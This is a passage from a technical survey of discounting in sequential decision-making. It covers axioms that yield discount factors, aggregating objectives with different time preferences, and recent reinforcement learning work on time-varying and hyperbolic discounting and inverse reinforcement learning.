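Pitis made a similar point in 2019 with an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever. The agent can take a low, middle or high path, and can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis gives the low path a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and also assigns utilities to four mixed routes that jump down. None of these numbers looks irrational. But fitting rewards to the high path and the four mixed routes with γ = 0.9 gives the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Every other γ below 1 reverses it too.

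To find out what rationality requires, Pitis had to decide what the agent's preferences are about. He rejected trajectories because they leave out what might have happened. For example, if an agent entered a dangerous area but was lucky enough to avoid harm, it is unclear whether to judge the risk it took or only the outcome. He chose "prospects" instead. A prospect (s, Π) is the whole random process that results when the agent starts in state s and follows policy Π, which may depend on the history.

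He assumes three axioms besides the four of expected utility. The first is that the agent is indifferent between two policies if they produce the same random process from its current state. Dynamic consistency requires that taking an action not change how the agent ranks the policies it could follow afterwards. Horizon continuity requires that the utility of following Π for n steps and then another policy approach the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

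The multiplier comes from dynamic consistency. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the policies Π that the agent could follow afterwards. Before acting, the agent ranks them by U(s, aΠ), the utility of taking action a in state s and then following Π. After acting, but before it learns which state comes next, it ranks them by the expected value of U(s′, Π), where s′ is the next state. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings identical, including the ranking of lotteries. But two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant, so there must be numbers R(s, a) and m(s, a) > 0 such that

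U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + m(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)] for every Π.

The added constant is the reward and the multiple is the discount factor. Both can vary with the state and action, because the argument applies to one state and one action at a time. The constants aₖ and bₖ in the definition of time-homogeneous utility come from the same fact about utility functions.

The argument does not require the multiplier to be below 1. The economists Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) had derived the same equation with a multiplier of at most 1, because they assumed that every sequence of steps has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Suppose a step had a multiplier above 1. Repeating it forever could have a finite utility only if its reward were zero. But then adding the step repeatedly to the start of any future with nonzero utility would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that some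 sequences can't happen. In chess, nobody can keep repeating the same opening move, so a player needs no opinion about a game made up only of that move. He therefore allows multipliers above 1, as long as horizon continuity ensures discounting in the long run.

Every MDP with a constant γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but as the cliff shows, preferences that satisfy them need not fit such an MDP. A constant γ can still lead to the right decisions. If U* is the utility of acting as well as possible, Pitis shows that for any γ below 1 the rewards

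R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)]

make an ordinary MDP with the same best policy and the same optimal values. For the traveller at γ = 0.9, the walk gets a reward of 9 − 9 = 0 and the train a reward of 10 − 9 = 1. The best trip, by train to the festival, is still worth 10.

This MDP can give the wrong value to any policy except the best one. It assigns 6.4 to taking the train to the museum and 5.4 to walking there, although she prefers to walk. An agent that always finds the best policy never has to compare these two trips, but one that hasn't worked out how to reach the festival would wrongly take the train to the museum. Pitis thinks agents with complicated goals may never find the best policy.

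### Memoryless preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach nearly the same equation with a single additional axiom. They return to preferences over finite trajectories, which are easier to compare than prospects. Their axiom, memorylessness, requires that if a trajectory h ends in state s, and A and B are lotteries over futures that begin in s, then

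the agent prefers h followed by A to h followed by B exactly when it prefers A to B.

Memorylessness means that the past doesn't affect how the agent ranks futures from its current state. The diner who dislikes eating pizza twice in a row violates it if the state leaves out yesterday's dinner. The traveller satisfies it because she prefers the festival to the museum regardless of how she arrived.

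The proof again relies on the uniqueness of utility. Putting a step e in front of every future leaves their ranking unchanged, so the new utilities must be a positive multiple of the old ones plus a constant. If doing nothing has utility 0, then for every future x,

u(ex) = r(e) + m(e)u(x).

So two numbers for each step are enough to describe the agent's preferences, whereas with only the axioms of expected utility, it might take a separate number for every trajectory. If the utilities also converge as trajectories become infinitely long, the agent has a best policy that is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state, even if γ isn't constant.

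Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that memorylessness resembles Koopmans's stationarity, but Koopmans obtained one constant discount factor because he also required that a person's ranking of what happens in the first two periods not depend on what happens later. The traveller would violate this condition, since her choice of journey depends on her plans in town. The independence axiom of expected utility doesn't rule this out, because it concerns alternative branches of a lottery, only one of which will happen, while the journey and the festival both happen.

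Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get an ordinary sum of rewards. Suppose two lotteries each contain a branch with probability p, and these two branches begin with the same history but continue differently. Additivity requires that replacing the shared history in both branches with another that ends in the same state never changes the ranking of the two lotteries, whatever their other branches contain.

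This forces every multiplier to be 1. Let x be a future with a utility other than 0, and toss a coin between x and nothing. It makes no difference whether heads brings x or heads brings nothing. Now put a step e in front of whatever heads brings. By additivity the agent is still indifferent, this time between these two lotteries:

- heads brings e and then x, and tails brings nothing;
- heads brings e alone, and tails brings x.

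Their expected utilities must be equal, so r(e) + m(e)u(x) = r(e) + u(x), and therefore m(e) = 1. The traveller violates additivity because the festival's advantage over the museum is 2 after the walk and 3.6 after the train.

In this account, a discount factor below 1 is not part of the agent's preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention in a footnote that one can imitate it by raising the probability that the process ends, which is Shapley's interpretation of discounting. If a process already has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each step, representing a discount factor of 0.9 means raising that chance to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent.

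### Which future to delay

Bowling and colleagues combine these results in one axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Their agent has preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, whether or not its surroundings are Markovian. For every step e there must be a number m between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B over histories, the agent is indifferent between the following:

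- e and then A with probability 1/(1 + m), and otherwise B;
- e and then B with probability 1/(1 + m), and otherwise A.

In the simplest case, m = 1, the agent gets A or B with probability one half each, and one of them comes only after the step e. The axiom requires the agent not to care which one is delayed, even if it likes A far more than B.

If m is below 1, the agent discounts whatever comes after e, so the outcome that follows e gets a higher probability to compensate. The walk has a multiplier of 0.5, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. A 2/3 chance of walking to the festival and a 1/3 chance of being at the museum straight away is worth 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 6 = 8. Swapping the festival and the museum gives 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 10, which is also 8.

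Setting the two expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + m gives

u(eA) − u(eB) = m × (u(A) − u(B)).

If B is the empty history, with utility 0, this becomes u(eA) = u(e) + m × u(A), which is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's equation with u(e) as the reward. Pitis derives the multiplier from a condition that doesn't mention it, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. Bowling and colleagues write it into the axiom, which lets them treat many kinds of task in the same way. If m = 1 for every step, their axiom is equivalent to additivity.

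They also state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if m may be any number from 0 upwards, but the equivalence fails when m is 0. The agent is then indifferent to everything after the step, while memorylessness requires it to keep all its earlier preferences. So the chess program's multiplier of 0 at the end of a game satisfies the axiom of Bowling and colleagues but not memorylessness. Pitis's theorem also excludes a multiplier of 0, since his multipliers are positive. He instead represents the end of a task by a final state that repeats forever.

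### An axiom for one constant multiplier

A fixed version of this axiom appeared in 2025 in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues. The paper studies agents with goals other than getting as much return as possible, such as finishing a video game with a score as close as possible to a target. The outcomes in its theory are returns, which already include discounting at a constant γ, rather than histories.

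Their axiom, fixed discount indifference, requires a single number α, above 0 and at most 1, such that for any two uncertain returns G and H the agent is indifferent between

- γG with probability 1/(1 + α), and otherwise H;
- γH with probability 1/(1 + α), and otherwise G.

Let f(c) be the utility of a certain return c. With G = c and H = 0, the axiom gives

f(γc) − f(0) = α × (f(c) − f(0)).

So multiplying any return by γ must multiply its utility, relative to that of a zero return, by the same factor α. If f(c) = c, then α = γ. If f(c) = c² and γ = 0.9, then α = 0.81. The same exchange between discount factor and utility function left γ undetermined in Fishburn and Rubinstein's theory. An agent whose utility is 1 if its return reaches 10 and 0 otherwise violates the axiom. With γ = 0.9, reducing a return of 10 to 9 would require α = 0, while reducing 20 to 18 would require α = 1.

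Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four axioms of expected utility exactly when rewards with the constant discount factor α can express them. The rewards may depend on a running total of what the agent has received, which the state must then include. This result can't explain why an agent should discount at a constant rate, because it starts from returns that already have a fixed γ.

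One can apply the same idea to histories by requiring the number m in the axiom of Bowling and colleagues to be the same for every step. The utility then satisfies u(ex) = r(e) + γu(x) for a single γ, and this is the ordinary discounted return. If the agent's preferences already have the form r(e) + m(e)u(x), one can also state the requirement without mentioning a number. For any two steps e and e′, the agent must be indifferent between

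- e and then A if a coin lands heads, e′ and then B if it lands tails;
- e and then B if the coin lands heads, e′ and then A if it lands tails.

The two expected utilities differ by half of (m(e) − m(e′)) × (u(A) − u(B)), so indifference for all A and B means that m(e) = m(e′). If a coin flip decides how the traveller gets to town, she prefers visiting the museum after walking and the festival after taking the train (worth 8.5 on average) to the reverse (worth 7.7), but with a constant γ she would be indifferent.

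Rationality doesn't seem to require this indifference. Even someone who discounts at a constant rate per hour will violate it if the steps take different amounts of time. If the train takes one hour and the walk takes five, a discount factor of 0.9 per hour gives them multipliers of 0.9 and 0.9⁵ (about 0.59), respectively.

### Calendar weights as multipliers

Calendar weights fit into the same framework if the agent's history reveals the date. If the weights dₜ are positive, the multiplier at date t is the ratio dₜ₊₁/dₜ, which also took the place of γ in an MDP with a clock in its state. Multiplying the ratios together reproduces the weights, because everything between the first and the last weight cancels:

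(d₁/d₀) × (d₂/d₁) × … × (dₜ/dₜ₋₁) = dₜ/d₀.

For the weights 1/(t + 1)², the first three multipliers are 1/4, 4/9 and 9/16. Their product is 1/16, the weight of date 3.

Memorylessness doesn't restrict these ratios. When the state includes a clock, all the futures that can follow a given state start at the same date. The axiom requires the agent to rank those futures the same way whatever happened earlier, which an agent with calendar weights does. But the axiom doesn't cover comparisons between a future that begins at date 3 and the same future beginning at date 7.

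Pitis's theory allows calendar weights even though he assumes that preferences over prospects depend on neither the date nor the history, because he shows how to construct states for which this assumption holds. Two histories belong to the same internal state if they end in the same external state and the agent ranks all future policies alike after both. For an exponential discounter with an unchanging reward function, all histories that end in the same external state belong to the same internal state. For an agent with the weights 1/(t + 1)², histories of different lengths generally lead to different rankings, so they belong to different internal states and the date becomes part of the state.

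Calendar weights that end at a fixed deadline have a multiplier of 0 on the last day, which only the axiom of Bowling and colleagues permits. Weights that rise towards midsummer have multipliers above 1, which Pitis permits but Bowling and colleagues don't. In both cases, one can instead keep every multiplier at 1 and put the weights into the rewards, which can vary by date once the clock is part of the state.

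Hyperbolic weights that measure delay from each new decision violate dynamic consistency, so no choice of multipliers can reproduce them. If an agent always measures delay from one fixed date, as Miller and Yampolskiy's agent does, multipliers can reproduce the weights, as they can any other weights that depend on calendar time.

The multiplier can still vary when the date is left out of the state. The traveller would make the same choices in any week of the year, so her utility is time-homogeneous, but she has two different multipliers. Homogeneity led to geometric weights earlier only because each date had a fixed weight, whatever the agent did. The axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency therefore yield the usual discounted return only if we also assume that the date doesn't matter, that every step has the same multiplier, and that this multiplier is below 1.

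### Two objectives with different discount factors

A constant γ may suit each of an agent's objectives but not their combination. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Each step of play gives a reward of 0.5, discounted with γ = 0.5, and each step of work gives a reward of 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

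| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and work from tomorrow. If it values plans the same way each day, it will put off work forever and end up with the worst plan in the table, even though it discounts each of its objectives exponentially.

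The agent might use a compromise discount factor for both objectives. Pitis also mentions a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. Suppose they value the same rewards, but Alice's discount factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5, and the robot uses 0.7. The robot can provide a reward of 28 at date 1, or rewards of 9 at date 0 and 20 at date 2.

| Discount factor | 28 at date 1 | 9 at date 0 and 20 at date 2 |
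|---|---|---|
| Alice: 0.9 | 25.2 | 9 + 16.2 = 25.2 |
| Bob: 0.5 | 14.0 | 9 + 5 = 14.0 |
| Robot: 0.7 | 19.6 | 9 + 9.8 = 18.8 |

Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the two rewards and the single one, but the robot prefers the single one. If the reward of 9 rises to 9.1, Alice and Bob both prefer the two rewards, and the robot still chooses the single one. No other compromise between their discount factors would make the robot indifferent, since 9 + 20γ² equals 28γ only when γ is 0.5 or 0.9.

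Pitis proves a general result of this kind for individual and combined preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency. He also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that the combined preferences are indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. If everyone also uses the same probabilities, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Pitis shows that these conditions cannot all be met for every possible set of individual preferences, because the individuals' discount factors may differ.

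For Alice and Bob, suppose the combined preferences have a multiplier m of their own, and take two futures between which Alice is indifferent but Bob is not. If Bob's utilities for them differ by D and his weight in the sum is w, the combined utilities differ by wD. Putting the same step in front of both futures leaves Alice indifferent and shrinks Bob's difference to 0.5D, so the combined difference becomes 0.5wD. It must also equal mwD, so m = 0.5. The same argument with two futures between which only Bob is indifferent gives m = 0.9, which is a contradiction.

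Harsanyi's weights don't depend on where a prospect begins, so this proof gives Alice and Bob weights that stay fixed over time. The conflict disappears if the robot keeps the discounted values it used at date 0. In the example of work and play, a step of play at date 1 is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a step of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. At date 2, play is worth 0.125 and work 0.243. The agent therefore plays once and works from then on, which was the best plan in the table.

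Pitis concludes that the combined reward must be non-Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the current state and action. He proposes enlarging the state, which adds one parameter for each objective. He says the agent has to remember that it has already played. But when each discount factor is constant, the agent only needs to know the date, because work becomes 1.8 times as important relative to play with each step.

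### Averaging 0.9 and 0.5

When all objectives share the same rewards, the combined agent has one list of weights. If the robot counts Alice and Bob equally, the weight of a reward t steps away is

(0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)/2.

| Date t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of date t + 1 relative to date t | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The ratio starts at the average of the two discount factors and rises towards 0.9, because Bob's part of the sum shrinks much faster than Alice's. Sozou's hyperbola is likewise an average of many exponential curves.

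As time passes, the robot can either recompute the average at every date, counting from the present, or keep the weights from date 0. Suppose it can provide a reward of 1 on one date or 1.25 on the next.

| Weights | 1 at date 0 or 1.25 at date 1, decided at date 0 | 1 at date 10 or 1.25 at date 11, decided at date 0 | 1 at date 10 or 1.25 at date 11, decided at date 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average restarted at each date | 1 or 0.875: takes the 1 | 0.175 or 0.196: waits | 1 or 0.875: takes the 1 |
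| Weights of date 0 kept | 1 or 0.875: takes the 1 | 0.175 or 0.196: waits | 0.175 or 0.196: waits |

If the robot restarts the average, it plans at date 0 to wait for the 1.25 at date 11 but abandons the plan at date 10. In Halevy's terms, its preferences are time invariant but not consistent. If it keeps the original weights, it carries out the plan and so is consistent, but it violates invariance by treating the same offer differently at date 0 and at date 10.

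The economists Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal drew this distinction for groups of people in 2018. Other economists had argued that a group without a dictator will generally have time-inconsistent preferences if its members have different discount rates. Millner and Heal replied that those economists had confused consistency with stationarity and time invariance. The group's preferences can't be stationary, but they can be consistent if the group gives up time invariance.

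If the robot keeps the original weights, Alice has 99.7 per cent of the combined weight by date 10, because the robot still discounts Bob's interests from date 0. At that date Bob cares as much about the present as he did at the start, so he may object that the robot almost ignores him. Restarting the average treats the two equally at every date, but then the robot can't be relied on to carry out its plans. Pitis proposes an intermediate strategy, called historical discounting, that gives up some consistency for more fairness between generations. He leaves open whether there is one correct time preference that every objective ought to use. If there were, Alice and Bob would have the same discount factor and the robot could use it too.

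## 2019 to 2026: planning and learning without exponential discounting

Recent work on planning and learning often gives an agent a "time-varying discount factor". The factor can vary with absolute time or with the delay from the present, and only the first ensures that the agent keeps its plans.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 at date 0 and 0.75 at every later date. One kind of agent multiplies the factors for each step, so at date 0 it gives a reward at date 3 a weight of 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53. Another kind applies its current factor to every future step, so at date 0 it gives the same reward a weight of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. The table shows how each agent values rewards of 100 at date 3 and 110 at date 4.

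| How the agent uses the factors | Decision at date 0 | Decision at date 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies one factor per step | 53.4 or 44.1: takes the 100 | 56.3 or 46.4: takes the 100 |
| Applies the current factor to the whole future | 85.7 or 89.6: plans to wait | 56.3 or 46.4: takes the 100 |

The agent that multiplies the factors has calendar weights, like the agents in Chen and Allen's model. At date 0 the factor of 0.95 scales both rewards equally, so removing it at date 1 doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The other agent always compares two successive dates by its current factor, so it is consistent only if that factor never changes.

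### A game between dates

The numbers in this example come from *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023), which studies the agent that applies its current discount factor to the whole future. Its motivating example is people who know they will care more about the future as they grow older but still want immediate rewards now.

Their model treats the agent at each date as a separate player who knows the discount factors of all later players. As with Lattimore and Hutter's sophisticated agent, the solution is a sub-game perfect equilibrium. Each player chooses the best action under its own discount factor, given what the later players will do.

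In equilibrium, a player may take an action that no player would choose if it controlled the whole future. In one of the paper's examples, the discount factor is 0.1 at date 0 and 0.8 afterwards. With full control, the first player would stay in the starting state, while any later player would move from there to a second state for no immediate reward. If the first player stays, the next player will make that move, so the first player instead moves to a third state, for an immediate reward of 4 and a reward of 3 on every later date.

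Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that an equilibrium exists, but their proof doesn't show how to find one. Gan and colleagues construct one for discount factors that converge to a limit. If the limit lies inside one of Smallwood's intervals, where a single policy stays optimal, all players after some date T want the same stationary policy, and working backwards from T gives the earlier players' actions. In the example of the machine that wears out, if the factors approach 0.9, eventually every player repairs it.

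The construction excludes limits that fall on the boundary between two intervals, which is about 0.60 for the machine. With a limit there, the factors could keep crossing the boundary, and the players might never settle on one policy. The paper shows that under weaker assumptions an approximate equilibrium exists, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing its action.

Working backwards takes more computation here than in an ordinary finite-horizon problem, because each player has to evaluate all the later players' choices with its own discount factor. Gan and colleagues also prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every problem. With a constant discount factor, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time.

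### Episodes of random length

Non-exponential weights can also come from a practical problem. A website doesn't know how long each visitor will stay, and it wants to earn as much as possible per visit. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, assume that the length H of a visit does not depend on what the site does. The reward at step h counts only if the visit lasts that long, so the expected total is

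P(H ≥ 1)E[r₁] + P(H ≥ 2)E[r₂] + P(H ≥ 3)E[r₃] + …

The weight of step h is therefore the probability that the visit reaches it. If a visit is equally likely to last one, two or three steps, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Shapley's constant chance of stopping is the special case that gives exponential weights. Conversely, any weights that start at 1, never increase and have a finite sum correspond to some distribution of visit lengths. The weights sum to the average length, so the theory excludes the weights 1/(1 + h), whose sum is infinite, but allows h^(−p) for any p above 1.

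These are calendar weights, with time measured from the start of the visit, so the plan that is best at the start stays best for as long as the visitor remains.

The site must also learn how visitors respond. The paper extends UCB-VI, a learning algorithm for fixed-length episodes. The new version ignores rewards beyond a step after which little weight remains, and keeps a separate estimate of each action's value for every earlier step. It updates these estimates by backward induction, using the ratio of successive weights in place of γ. The estimates are deliberately optimistic about actions the algorithm has rarely tried, so it explores them.

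Mandal and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward lost over T visits compared with the best policy. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, the regret is at most of the following order, apart from logarithmic factors:

- √(|S||A|T) / (1 − γ)^1.5 for geometric weights;
- √(|S||A|) × T^(p/(2p − 1)) for weights h^(−p) with p of at least 2.

At p = 2 the regret grows like T^(2/3), so halving the guaranteed average loss per visit takes eight times as many visits, compared with four times under geometric weights. The paper gives similar bounds for a site that has to estimate the distribution of lengths from past visits.

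The bounds hold relative to the best policy that isn't given each visit's length in advance. The paper also claims them relative to a policy that is given the length, which cannot be right in general. Suppose half of all visits last one step and half last two, and the site must choose between a reward of 0.6 at the first step and 1 at the second. The best policy without the length always takes the 0.6. A policy given the length could earn 0.6 from short visits and 1 from long ones, an average of 0.8, and learning cannot remove this difference of 0.2 per visit.

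### Building a hyperbola from exponential curves

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation with a constant γ. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, found a way to use these algorithms for hyperbolic weights. As in Sozou's model, an average of exponential curves can be a hyperbola:

∫ γ^(κt) dγ = 1/(1 + κt), taken from γ = 0 to γ = 1.

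With κ = 1, for example, the average of γ² over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/3, the hyperbolic weight for a delay of two steps. Because a return is a weighted sum of rewards, the hyperbolic value of an action is likewise the average of its exponential values, provided that all of them are calculated for the same later policy. The method also works for any other weights that are weighted averages of exponential ones.

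A program can learn only a finite number of exponentially discounted values. With κ = 1 and ten evenly spaced discount factors from 0 to 0.9, a delay of two steps gets a weight of 0.285 instead of 0.333. A delay of 100 steps gets about 0.000003 instead of 0.0099, so distant rewards count for almost nothing. Fedus and colleagues therefore place more of their discount factors close to 1. A single neural network takes the agent's observations and outputs a set of action values for each factor.

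They first tested the method on a choice between paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The agent risks dying at each step. This risk is the same at every step of an attempt but varies between attempts, and the agent can't observe it. When the risk is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.05, path i has an expected reward of i/(1 + 0.05i²).

An agent that uses a single discount factor can choose the best path and still misjudge the value of the others. At γ = 0.975, the fourth path has the highest estimated value, and it is one of the two best. But a tenth path would be valued at 0.80, below the first path's 0.98, although their true values are 1.67 and 0.95. The mean squared error over all paths was 0.002 for the hyperbolic estimate and 0.566 for the best single γ tested in the paper.

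The hyperbolic estimate's accuracy depended on a good guess for κ. Its error was 0.493 when κ was set to twice its true value, and 0.814 when κ was set to half, which was worse than the best single γ. When the risks came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic estimate was only slightly better than γ = 0.975, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266.

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent. The hyperbolic version did better than the original in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built another version that learned the same set of values but chose its actions using only one of them, which was discounted exponentially. This version did about as well, so choosing actions hyperbolically added no clear benefit. The gains probably came from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, which improves the network's internal representation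 of the game.

### Keeping the weights of date 0

Fedus and colleagues' agent restarts its hyperbolic discounting at every step, so it has delay weights and can abandon its plans. This doesn't matter in the path problem, because the agent makes only one decision. In a longer task, restarting also conflicts with Sozou's reason for using a hyperbola, because an agent that survives should come to expect less danger.

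Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, keep the weights fixed at date 0 instead. Suppose the agent approximates its weights by the mixture w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + … When it reaches date t, its algorithm replaces each wᵢ by

wᵢγᵢᵗ / (w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …).

This shifts weight towards the larger discount factors as time passes, just as the robot that kept its original weights came to favour Alice over Bob. If each γᵢ is a possible value for the chance of surviving each step, and wᵢ is the probability the agent initially assigns to that value, then the formula is Bayes's rule and the new weight is the probability the agent assigns to it after surviving t steps.

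The paper describes the resulting policy as time-consistent, which it is when judged by the weights of date 0. The algorithm replaces an agent that always discounts hyperbolically from the present with one that has calendar weights, as Miller and Yampolskiy's rewrite does. It doesn't reconcile the original agent's conflicting preferences. Moghimi and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds the best plan assuming precommitment. They also write that it captures "preference reversals", but these are differences between an early and a late choice as judged from date 0, and the agent never changes its mind about either choice.

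Their algorithm, RIGOR, also allows for attitudes to risk. A risk-averse agent's best action may depend on how much reward it has already received, so RIGOR's neural network takes the state, the date and a running total of rewards as inputs. It predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action rather than the average. If the final date is known, exact backward induction with the factors dₜ₊₁/dₜ gives an optimal policy, and RIGOR uses the network to approximate it.

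A small example shows how discounting and risk interact. An agent on a grid can head for one of six targets. Five of them give one of two rewards with equal probability, and the other always gives a reward of 20. The table shows the best target for each combination.

| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, at date 3 | 40 or 0, at date 1 |
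| Moderately averse | 40 or 10, at date 5 | 70 or 20, at date 9 |
| Strongly averse | 20 for certain, at date 7 | 40 or 30, at date 11 |

Hyperbolic weights make the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and the risk-averse agents choose later ones. Between dates 1 and 3, the hyperbolic weight falls by half and the exponential weight by 36 per cent. But between dates 7 and 11, the hyperbolic weight falls by only a third, while the exponential weight falls by 59 per cent. A hyperbolic agent therefore loses less value by waiting for the fairly safe reward at date 11.

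For problems without a final date, the paper suggests capping the ratio of successive weights at a value below 1, so that discounting eventually becomes exponential. From then on, a certain type of risk-averse agent loses little by ignoring risk. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most βD²/8, where β measures the agent's risk aversion and D is the total remaining weight.

### What the experiments show

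In one experiment by Moghimi and colleagues, an investor starts with 100 and has two goals. The first costs 100 halfway through 30 periods, and the second costs 150 at the end and is worth twice as much. A risk-neutral agent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.05 paid for the early goal in 44 per cent of simulations, compared with 28 per cent for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. They take this as evidence that exponential discounting can't capture such preferences.

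But rewards arrive on only two dates here, so a risk-neutral agent's choices depend only on the ratio between the weights it gives those dates. The hyperbolic agent gives the late date 0.7 times the weight of the early one. An exponential agent with γ ≈ 0.977 has the same ratio and would make the same choices. The experiment therefore shows the effect of steeper discounting between the two dates, not of the hyperbola's shape.

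The Atari experiments are larger, with three runs on each of 50 games. The agent was risk-neutral and used ten discount factors and κ = 0.05. The table compares its scores with those of four other agents.

| Compared with | Games in which the consistent agent did better | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture that restarts at every step | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same, with the date as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
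| Ten horizons, acting on the largest γ | 36 | 17.0% |
| One horizon, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

The average gain over the restarted mixture was 39.9 per cent. More than half of the median gain disappeared when the restarted mixture also received the date. The two exponential agents did not receive the date, so their results do not isolate the effect of the weights.

The restarted mixture also has a handicap unrelated to consistency. With the paper's settings, the smallest of the ten discount factors is 0 and carries about a third of the weight, so the approximate weights begin 0.98, 0.64 and 0.62, whereas the hyperbola begins 1, 0.95 and 0.91. An agent that restarts the mixture undervalues the future in this way at every step, while the consistent agent does so only at date 0, because the factor 0 contributes nothing from date 1 onward. The consistent agent also grows more patient during a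 game, which helps when the score is a plain total of rewards. Keeping the weights of date 0 clearly improved scores in these tests, but the improvement may be due as much to greater patience as to consistency.

In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) let the program learn how to combine the discount factors, and the combination can differ from state to state. The program learns to predict the undiscounted total of future rewards, so the discount factors only help it learn and do not express a preference about time.

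They tried it on three tasks in a small grid world, one after another. Each task favours a different horizon, defined as 1/(1 − γ) steps. A single horizon of 16 or 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered items, and one between 32 and 512 steps worked best for reaching a goal past lava. For the third task, which includes a jackpot of 36 points that disappears after 2,116 steps, the best single horizon was 128 steps.

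In every run, the program reached the jackpot and scored at least 36 of a possible 40 points. It often missed the small rewards that made up the other 4 points, and in five runs its mixture favoured discount factors that do worse on their own. Its state records position and direction but not the date, so it cannot learn to act differently once the jackpot has gone. Samiei and colleagues did not compare it with other methods that adapt the discount factor.

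### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask how much an observer could learn about these rewards with unlimited data.

The answer depends partly on how the agent handles its own inconsistency. In the paper's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has a reward of 30. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive agent buys the membership but doesn't exercise, a sophisticated agent never buys it, and a precommitted agent ("resolute" in the paper) buys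 it and exercises. An observer who assumes the wrong type of agent will infer the wrong rewards.

Skalse and Abate study agents that sometimes make mistakes, more often when the alternatives are close in value. The frequency of each choice reveals the differences between the values of the actions in a state but not their general level, so adding the same number to the value of every action in a state leaves behaviour unchanged. They prove that this is the only ambiguity for naive and sophisticated agents in environments that always end within a fixed number of steps.

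The ambiguity causes trouble if the observer then plans for the agent with a different discount. Suppose someone who gives the next step a weight of 1/2 can take either a job worth 2 or a course that leads to one further reward. Her choices show that she values the course at 3 in total, but several combinations of the course's own reward and the later one would explain this.

| Reward from the course | Reward afterwards | Value at her weight of 1/2 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
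|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 6 | −6 | 3 | 0.6 |

An observer who plans for her with γ = 0.9 should recommend the course in the first two cases and the job in the third, but he cannot tell from her behaviour which case is true. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for every reward function in almost every environment of this kind, whenever the two discounts differ at the first step.

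The theorem also covers exponential agents. If the woman discounted with γ = 0.5, the table would be the same. The problem comes from the mismatch between her discount and the observer's. But if the agent is non-exponential, an observer who assumes exponential discounting can't avoid a mismatch, at least over longer horizons. More evidence could reduce the ambiguity. If the woman could also choose between the later reward and something else, her choices would show how much she values that reward.

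### Discounting in the training of language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often receives a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1 and that people rarely explore other values. The paper describes published frameworks, and companies may use other settings internally.

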